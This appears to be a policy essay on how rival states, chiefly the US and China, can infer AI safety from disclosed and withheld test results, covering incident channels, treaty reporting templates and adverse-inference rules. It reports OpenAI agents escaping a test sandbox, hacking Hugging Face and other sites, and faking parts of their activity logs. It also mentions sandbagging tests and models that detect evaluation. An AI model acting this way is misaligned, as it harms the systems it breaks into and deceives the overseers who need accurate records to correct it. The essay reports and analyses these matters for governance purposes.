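Other official statements about foreign systems are harder to check. In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by training on their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The accusation concerns theft and gives no evidence about how safe either side's models are.

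A government that reports on a rival's system wants readers to think worse of the system, so readers should suspect the government of withholding favorable results. If the American institute tested a Chinese model and published nothing, that would be weak evidence that the model did well.

A third country, C, can learn a good deal from reports by both sides. In the running example, suppose A wants C's estimate of its score x to be high, and B wants it to be low. If both have the result, C always learns it, because A publishes if the score is higher than C would assume after silence, and B publishes if it is lower. If each side independently has the result half the time, C estimates x at 1/2 when neither publishes, and learns the score 50% of the time. If A were the only source, C would learn the score 29% of the time, because A would publish only scores above 0.41.

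This helps C only when B can test A's system. An American institute can download a Chinese open model, but a Chinese institute can't download a closed American one.

### An unpublished framework in Washington

The White House decided in August 2026 not to publish its updated framework for the voluntary testing of advanced models, according to *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The commentary relies on reporting by Axios. The public won't learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use, which "trusted partners" get early access to models, or what the tests find.

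Foreign governments will still see which models American companies release. If they assume that a released model has passed its test, they still won't know the pass mark. In the earlier example of easy tests, the two pass marks were 0.09 and 0.5. A pass is worth about 0.55 on the easy test and 0.75 on the hard one. If B considers the two tests equally likely, a pass is worth about 0.62, which is closer to 0.55 than to 0.75 because systems pass the easy test more often. If A keeps its pass mark secret, it therefore gets less credit than it deserves when its test is strict and more when its test is lenient.

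This secrecy doesn't show that the American tests are lenient. The White House may want to stop attackers from learning about weaknesses, or companies from training their models to pass the tests. It may also want to treat companies differently without explaining why. Londoño accepts that some details should stay classified, but sees no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model. He also says secrecy invites suspicions of cronyism, though he offers no evidence of it.

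As with any consistent refusal to comment, B should infer little from a missing result unless officials begin to announce the good ones.

Officials can also reveal a test result by acting on it. Londoño says the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after deeming them unsafe for release. Another state could see the controls without seeing the tests, but it couldn't tell whether officials had found a dangerous ability or wanted to keep a valuable one at home.

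### Allies who compared methods

The international network of AI safety institutes has run joint tests, but its third exercise was mainly about how to test. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists eight countries as participants, among them Britain, Singapore, Japan and Kenya, along with the European Commission. The United States isn't listed, but the list begins with "including" and may be incomplete, so the omission is weak evidence that the US didn't take part.

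The institutes tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The two models in this part are identified only as Model A and Model B. In their best languages, Model A behaved safely in about 57% of cases and Model B in about 35%. An earlier exercise with conversational tasks had pass rates as high as 99%, but it used different models and covered different subjects.

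Readers learn that some agents have weak safeguards, but not which companies' agents they are, so governments don't have to defend their own countries' companies and no company comes under suspicion.

The institutes said they concentrated on methods because agent testing is new and small changes in method can greatly change the outcome. The findings support this. The institutes used other AI models as judges, and one judge disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people. If every disagreement favoured the tested model, a 50% pass rate from human reviewers would become 73% from that judge. A state that could choose the judge could improve its published score without making its system safer.

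Britain led the cybersecurity part, in which software faults affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed. If a model failed 50 of 100 tasks and faults affected 40% of those failures, its true success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. UK AISI notes that the models could still have solved the affected tasks in other ways, and that more capable models probably would have.

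The institutes may also have avoided naming models in their results because they depend on companies for access. That motive would have led to the same design, so we can't tell from the design whether it played a part. Either way, B can use a report like this, even though it names no model, to ask A who judged the answers, how many attempts the system had, and whether the test software worked.

### China's list of risks

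TC260, a Chinese technical committee on cybersecurity standards, released China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. The framework covers models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, which are among the dangers that worry American researchers most. It also recommends that developers check safety during training. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the framework is guidance and gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to follow a model's training.

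Naming a danger is not the same as reporting a test for it, but an American analyst might still reason that Chinese developers are now more likely to have tested for deception. If the framework raised the analyst's estimate of that chance from 50% to 75%, the probability of a serious problem behind their silence would rise from 42% to 60%, as the earlier table shows. But a voluntary request may not change what developers do, so the analyst would need some sign that they had followed it, such as job advertisements for testers or research papers on deception.

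China's binding rules give its officials more information than they give anyone abroad. Zhao told The Indian Express that some companies must complete security assessments and file documents before launching a service, and that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. These duties apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Publishing a model's weights may not count as offering a service. Systems that a company uses only internally or builds for the armed forces also seem to fall outside the rules. The results that reach Chinese regulators may therefore include little about the systems a rival would most like to understand.

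In America, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed in an essay that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's. The essay also called for blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge a proposal like the evaluator one by its effect on competition as well as safety. A Chinese refusal to copy it would not show that Chinese companies had something to hide.

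### What companies report and leave out

Most detailed results come from companies, which publish them with new models. A company can test a model before adding safeguards, to see what it is able to do, and again afterwards, to see whether the safeguards hold. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared what companies had reported about models that are now old:

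| Model | Public weights? | Safety tests the company reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | No | Before and after safeguards |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 | No | Before safeguards only |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 | No | After safeguards only, with little on methods |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | Yes | A general statement that testers had found no meaningful help for malicious users |
| Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 | Yes | Basic tests after safeguards |
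| DeepSeek's R1 | Yes | None |

A reader who applied the unraveling argument would be suspicious of both Google and Anthropic. Google might have left out the tests without safeguards because its model gave too much information about dangerous subjects, and Anthropic might have left out the tests with safeguards because its safeguards were weak.

Bowen and colleagues then ran their own tests. They asked four models weapons-related chemistry questions that were harmless enough for a model to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lowest, at 45%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75%. The researchers then turned the questions into plainly dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three models complied with fewer than 15%. These tests suggest that Anthropic and Google had left out results that would have reassured people.

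The evidence is thin because it covers only chemistry and the researchers had no access to the models without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept, and their thresholds for labelling models safe or unsafe were arbitrary. But it shows how suspicion can mislead. Google may never have run the missing tests, or may not have wanted to reveal that its model was less knowledgeable than OpenAI's. A low score for dangerous knowledge is reassuring about safety, but it is also a drawback for a company that sells knowledge. A state that wants to seem both careful and powerful faces a similar conflict.

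The companies that published their models' weights reported least, although outsiders could check their models most easily. Strategic disclosure theory offers one explanation, which is that a company gains little by paying to prove something others will soon find out. These companies may also have done less testing. Only the first explanation predicts that such a company would report more when it releases a closed model, because outsiders could no longer do the checking.

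Later evidence doesn't suggest that reporting has steadily improved. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people were using the models. Part of the fall may be because the 2025 survey used new criteria and added companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The index also covers much more than safety tests, so a company could publish thorough safety tests and still score badly.

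Weak reporting on what happens after release is a particular problem for B, because accidents and misuse can expose failures that the tests missed.

### How incidents came to light

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to OpenAI's report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

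For about a week, OpenAI couldn't report what its agents had done because it didn't know. A government that relied on OpenAI for information wouldn't have known either, and B could easily have mistaken that government's silence for concealment.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal used for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

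Three delays matter in a case like this. The first, between the intrusion and the company's discovery of it, depends on how well the company monitors its agents. The second, between the discovery and the warning to the victim, depends much more on the company's choices, though staff may need some days to be sure of the facts. The victim may then delay public disclosure, for instance because a government wants to repair the portal first. Someone who knows only the dates of the intrusion and the public admission can't tell who was slow. A reporting duty that starts when a company learns of an incident doesn't shorten the first delay, and a company that monitors its agents badly may still comply fully.

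OpenAI's acknowledgement is only modest evidence that it would report incidents nobody else could discover. Australian officials control the portal's records, so they could have found the intrusion themselves. A company that expects exposure has good reason to disclose the incident first, whether or not it is generally candid. An intrusion into OpenAI's internal systems would be a better test of its candour, but outsiders might never hear of one.

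Outsiders could compare a company's list of incidents with victims' reports to estimate how many incidents neither noticed. In an invented example, a company's own search finds 20 intrusions by its agents, and victims independently report 10, of which the company had found 5. If the company found the same share of all intrusions, one half, there were 40 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so 15 remain unknown. The true figure would probably be higher, because intrusions that are easy for one side to notice are likely to be easy for the other too.

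### Agreeing to talk

Warning a foreign government is more delicate when the two countries are rivals. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how, if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, Washington or Beijing would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

The US and Chinese governments took a first step in September 2026. After meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the governments agreed a few days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House gave a similar account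 but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said that the first session took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The link to trade gives each side more to offer in return for information, but also more to lose by providing it. If China admitted to an alarming test result, the United States might use it to demand better terms on tariffs or chips. This gives China a reason to stay vague, as in the earlier example of a proposal that A can veto.

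President Trump told reporters that he was holding back because the United States led China by at least a year. "I'm not looking to open it up", he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Daley's analysis predicts this attitude in a state that thinks its lead is decisive. If Beijing takes the remark at face value, it should expect the United States to stay silent about capabilities whatever the safety tests show. But Trump was also speaking to American voters, who may like to hear that their country is ahead and keeping its secrets.

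The size of the American lead is uncertain. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A gap in scores doesn't directly show how many months ahead the American models are, and the comparison may leave out the most advanced American systems. An American leader who believed the gap was closing would have more reason to want early warnings from China.

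Who should disclose first is also in dispute. Dong's complaint that American companies assess their own closed models implies that the companies should open those assessments to outsiders. The US government could reply that it would then share information and get none in return. A simultaneous exchange would answer both objections, but only for results that each side could check.

Some American specialists want to start with more limited exchanges. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the two governments would first share limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and negotiate detailed disclosure rules later. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to contain advanced models and how to test systems that can detect when they are being tested. James Andrew Lewis, who has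 negotiated with China, doubted that arms control was the right framework, partly because the necessary data don't exist.

A weakness of Chan's proposal is that each side would choose what to share, so B should treat the incidents A mentions as a sample A selected, not a full count. Still, the discussions would require few resources, and officials would learn whom to call.

Sheehan's proposal avoids part of the problem, because a government can explain how it tests for deception without saying how any system performed. Bessent seemed to favour something similar in November. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. The two rivals, like the allied institutes, may find it easier to share methods than results.

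### What an early warning would prove

The incident channel could do more than a general exchange of views, because an early warning is evidence that an incident was an accident. Suppose agents from A break into B's power network, and B sees a 20% chance that A meant them to. If B discovers the intrusion and asks about it, A will call it an accident whether or not it was one, so B learns nothing from the answer. But a state that had attacked on purpose would rarely warn B before B discovered the intrusion, since the warning would help B defend itself.

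Suppose A would warn B before B noticed 60% of the time after an accident, and 5% of the time after a deliberate attack. An early warning then reduces the chance that the attack was deliberate to 0.01/0.49, or about 2%. If no warning comes, the chance rises to 0.19/0.51, or about 37%. (These numbers are invented too.)

Now suppose A's companies are as slow to notice accidents as OpenAI was in July, so A warns B after only 10% of them. A missing warning then raises the chance of a deliberate attack only from 20% to 21%. B learns almost nothing from the silence, because A usually wouldn't have known about an accident. The channel would become more useful if companies watched their agents better, even if the diplomats changed nothing. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan doesn't involve private companies. That is a serious gap, since companies will often have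 the facts first.

The governments also have to agree on what counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times wonders whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify. Without a definition, a government can always explain a missing warning by saying that the event seemed too small.

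Earlier direct lines between the United States and China have been unreliable. Lim and Kok recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An unanswered call in a crisis may mean only that officials are waiting for instructions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University nevertheless sees an advantage in the proposal, because it requires the two sides to recognise shared weaknesses but not to trust each other first.

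### From Shenzhen to the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said on television the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements after the talks included the agreement.

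The omission could mean that the Chinese side understood the conversation differently, that the leaders had agreed only on a general principle, or that officials hadn't had time to settle a text. Bessent's own wording is ambiguous, since he first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of major military operations. The later wording would let a machine decide a great deal by itself. Even a written promise would be cheap talk at present, but it would record what each side had promised, so later evidence could contradict it.

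The two sides set the next round of the AI dialogue, which was separate from the leaders' meeting, for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. As of that date, the dialogue had produced an agreement to keep talking and a plan for a channel, but no announced exchange of test results.

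## Treaty rules on reporting templates and adverse inference

A reporting template is a fixed form that lists the tests and results each party to a treaty must report. Adverse inference means treating a party's failure to provide information as evidence that the information is unfavourable to it. If a treaty between states A and B used both, the template would show B what A had left out, and the adverse-inference rule would settle in advance what B could conclude from the omission.

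### What each part of a template does

With a fixed list of tests, B knows what to look for and A can't choose its most flattering results. Preventing that choice matters because, in the experiments, requiring senders to show more evidence did little when they could pick it from a large pool. The list will go out of date, so the parties need a way to add tests without renegotiating the treaty.

If state A registers a safety test before running it, as researchers do with drug trials, state B knows that a result should exist. A can then no longer withhold the result and pass for a state that never ran the test.

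A "not run" box with space for reasons lets an honest A that has no result distinguish itself from an A that is hiding one. A dishonest A must then lie where it could otherwise have said nothing, and later evidence can expose the lie. B can also check some of the reasons, such as a lack of trained staff, against what it knows about A's institute.

A duty to run a minimum set of tests deals with strategic ignorance. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe how a company that has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment has a reason to skip the assessment, or do it badly if no rule sets how thorough it must be.

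Restricted annexes are for results that A can't safely publish. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, contains a domestic version in which large developers confidentially send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. An annex shared with B would keep A's results from terrorists and commercial competitors, but A most fears B seeing them. The most sensitive results would therefore have to go to a neutral body that told B only whether A had complied.

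### One cyber test, reported by a state with a bad result

Suppose the treaty requires a test in which the system tries to take over a simulated company network without human help. A system that succeeds in more than 10% of attempts needs extra controls. A's system succeeds in 31%. An honest A might fill in the page like this (the entries are invented):

| Line on the form | A's entry | How A could still mislead B |
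|---|---|---|
| Test | Cyber 4, network takeover | Train the system to do badly on this test |
| Date registered | 3 March, before the first attempt | Try the test privately in February, then register a weaker system |
| System | Model K, version 2.1, in government use | Test a version that nobody uses any more |
| Method | 100 attempts of four hours, standard tools | Set up the tools badly |
| Result without safeguards | 31 takeovers (margin of error 23% to 41%) | Discard successful attempts as "faulty" |
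| Result with safeguards | 4 takeovers | Count safeguards that its own forces will switch off |
| Required tests not run | Cyber 6, power grid: no safe test site | Never build the site |
| Incidents since last report | None known | Avoid looking for any |
| Restricted annex | Attack logs, for inspectors only | Move anything embarrassing into the annex |

Once A has registered the test, it can't easily hide the 31%. A blank line would stand out, and "not run" would contradict the register unless A could explain why it cancelled the test. A's best chances to cheat are therefore before registration or by running the test poorly. B can reduce these chances if the treaty specifies the tools and time per attempt and lets inspectors repeat a few random attempts.

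The page can also mislead B even when every entry is true. Four takeovers in 100 attempts looks reassuring, although an attacker who can try 50 times would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. The limit should therefore depend on how many attempts an attacker could make.

A could also narrow what its inspectors look at. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A treaty should set the period and the questions, or treat A's choice of them as part of A's report.

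### What tribunals have concluded from silence

On 22 October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain argued that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and Albania denied knowing about them. The International Court of Justice held in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) that Albania's control of the territory did not by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof. But because such control often prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof, the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that this evidence left no room for reasonable doubt.

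Two kinds of evidence persuaded the judges that Albania must have known about the minefield. Albania had watched the channel closely, yet it complained about British ships there without mentioning the mines, and it never opened an investigation. The Court's experts also found that the minelayers would have needed at least two hours, passing about 500 metres from the coast, and that observers at an Albanian lookout post could see and hear a blacked-out motor ship on a moonless night. The judges did not accept that Albania had conspired with Yugoslavia to lay the mines, because such a serious charge needed greater certainty.

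Britain also withheld evidence. Citing secrecy, it refused the judges' request for naval orders that might have shown whether its warships had been sent to spy on Albania's defences, and its witnesses wouldn't answer questions about the orders. The judges drew no adverse conclusion, partly because the ships had not opened fire after hitting the mines. They also mentioned the British representative's assurance, which they couldn't check, that the orders dealt only with what to do if Albania fired. Albania's silence counted heavily because it fitted the physical evidence, while Britain had a plausible military reason for refusing and the events didn't contradict its account.

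In the Canada-Aircraft dispute, Brazil complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Canada was subsidising aircraft exports through cheap loans. The panel asked for the terms of one loan, and Canada refused. Canada argued that Brazil had not yet made a sufficient case and that the panel's confidentiality rules were inadequate, though Canada itself had asked for such rules. In 1999 the WTO Appellate Body rejected both arguments and held that members have a duty to answer a panel's requests for information. It assumed that Canada had the information because Canada had never said otherwise.

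The panel did not draw the inference Brazil wanted, because Brazil had not tried to show that the loan was cheaper than a commercial one. The Appellate Body said it might well have decided differently, but it found no legal error, so Canada won the point. It also explained that an adverse inference is a conclusion that the facts, including the refusal, must reasonably support, and not a punishment.

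The WTO's subsidies agreement has firmer rules for some other cases. A panel should draw adverse inferences when a party doesn't cooperate, after taking advice on whether the requests for information were reasonable. The agreement also discourages panels from later seeking information that would help a party that had unreasonably withheld it.

Anti-dumping law goes furthest in putting parties that withhold information at a disadvantage. Governments may impose duties on goods that foreign companies export at unfairly low prices, but they can't force those companies to hand over their records. If a company refuses necessary information or fails to supply it within a reasonable time, WTO rules let investigators decide on the "facts available", which may come from the company's competitors. Under these rules, a company that doesn't cooperate may get a worse result than one that does, but investigators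 should not reject imperfect information from a company that has done its best.

When a company does not cooperate, the United States applies "adverse facts available", choosing from the available facts those that hurt the company. In a related subsidy case that Canada brought, American officials found unreported assistance when they checked companies' records and presumed that it was a subsidy they could offset with duties. The WTO ruled against this practice in 2020. B could easily make the same mistake if it discovered a test that A had not reported and assumed, without further evidence, that the system had failed it.

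### When to presume the worst

A treaty could require state B to treat a result missing from state A's report as a score of 0. If B knows that A has the result and can disclose it at no cost, unraveling would lead B to the same conclusion without the rule. The rule still protects B from its own leaders, who might give A too much benefit of the doubt.

The rule is unfair if A may have no result. In the earlier case, there is a 50% chance that A has one. If silence is worth 0, every A with a result discloses it, so only states with nothing to report stay silent. Their average score is 1/2. Requiring B to concede 0 to states it correctly believes to be average would be a punishment rather than an inference in the Appellate Body's sense.

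Adverse inference also penalizes a party that withholds scores for honest reasons, such as protecting military secrets. Suppose proving a score reveals secrets whose loss lowers A's payoff by 0.3. A would normally disclose only scores above 0.6. Under the rule, it would disclose scores above 0.3, so B would learn much more, but A's average payoff would fall from 0.38 to about 0.25, and A might refuse to sign. If a well-designed annex reduced the loss from disclosure to 0.05, the rule would lower A's average payoff only from 0.455 to 0.451. The parties should therefore agree on a secure annex before they agree on adverse inference.

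Whether the rule discourages testing depends on which tests it covers. If it applied only to tests that A had registered, A could avoid it by registering none. If it also covered required tests that A had not run, A would get 0 from silence whether or not it had run the test, so it would run any required test that cost less than 1/2. Outside the required list, a presumption would probably do more harm than good, because it would encourage strategic ignorance.

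A milder rule, modelled on "facts available", would replace a missing score with a default figure, such as the worst result that any party had reported for a similar system. The default has to be low, because if it were 0.3 and A could disclose freely, A would publish every score above 0.3 and hide the lower ones, which indicate a serious problem.

### What existing laws require of companies

The closest existing models for such a treaty are reporting laws in the European Union and three American states. These laws require companies to report to officials of the jurisdiction that passed the law, whereas the treaty would require governments to report to rival countries.

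| Law | Incident reports | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | "Serious incidents" without undue delay; the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Companies that follow the code give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and evaluations when they release it |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Companies describe how they assess risks, but the law prescribes no particular standards |
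| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Same definition as California, within 72 hours | Companies publish their own safety frameworks |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same definition as California | Companies need outside safety auditors |

None of these laws contains a template like the one sketched above, with a public list of tests that every company must run in the same way. The EU code comes closest because it specifies what a model report must contain, but signing it is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. Illinois was the first American state to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

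The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty in California at $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face breach?

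Jonathan Snow, an official at California's emergency services office, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of critical incident in the state's law require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to evade the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

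KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and not trying to elicit deception. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after Snow had spoken, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that there was deception. The question of catastrophic risk remains open, and Arnold and Llerena consider that the hardest condition to meet.

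One objection is that the law requires a report only if an incident involved deception or greater risk, but officials may need the report to find out whether it did. A treaty could avoid this problem by using a trigger that is easier to observe, such as an agent entering an outside computer system without permission.

Officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, had each informed the European Commission before going public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. By October the EU was investigating both companies, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted doubts about whether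 the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

OpenAI's later conduct shows how uneven reporting can be under a vague duty. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German wiki, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Outside researchers had counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents there between May and July. But OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The absence of a report is weak evidence that OpenAI was hiding something, because the AI Office already knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, and the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

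KQED warned in July that the lack of similar disclosures from companies such as Meta didn't mean that nothing had happened to them. Days later, Meta disclosed a breakout of its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November under laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The suit concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, not its decision to disclose the breach, but other companies may still conclude that disclosing a breach exposes them to lawsuits. That is a reason for a treaty to treat reported incidents more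 leniently than concealed ones.

### Who would decide, and what they could check

The EU has strong enforcement powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. The office can seek fines for incomplete or misleading answers, and evaluate the model itself if the answers aren't sufficient. American companies answer because they want to sell in Europe. State B could press state A's companies in the same way, but not A's armed forces. The AI Act doesn't cover military systems either.

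An international body would have much weaker powers. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, within political limits. They don't think states can yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but they expect that a few years of serious effort would make this possible. They expect verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of such effort.

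At first, such a body could collect the forms, compare them with the register, question A's testers and repeat tests on open models. It could not confirm that A had tested the system it named, or that A had run no secret tests beforehand. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and that can run computations without revealing private data. In principle, A could bring its model there, the body could bring the test, and B would see only the result.

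Someone also has to decide whether a blank line justifies an adverse inference. If B decides alone, it can invent an omission whenever it wants to leave the agreement. Anti-dumping law has a similar weakness, because the investigators work for the importing country, whose producers benefit from a finding against the foreign company. A better arrangement would have independent experts decide whether A held the result and whether A could have disclosed it safely through the annex. If they answered yes to both, B could suspend a part of its restraint, specified in advance by the treaty, until A supplied the result.

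An advantage of this remedy is that no one has to collect a fine from A. International tribunals struggle to enforce their decisions against unwilling states. Albania, for example, did not settle Britain's claim for compensation until 1992. The WTO's Appellate Body lost the ability to hear new appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A or B could similarly stop a panel from working by refusing to appoint experts, so the treaty should let an outside party fill any vacancy.

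The body could also receive information from people inside A. The EU's AI Office runs an inbox where engineers and contractors can anonymously report violations and answer follow-up questions. If A agreed to a similar inbox under the treaty, an engineer who used it would not be spying for B. A would probably exclude military staff, so the inbox would be most useful for exposing false reports about commercial systems.
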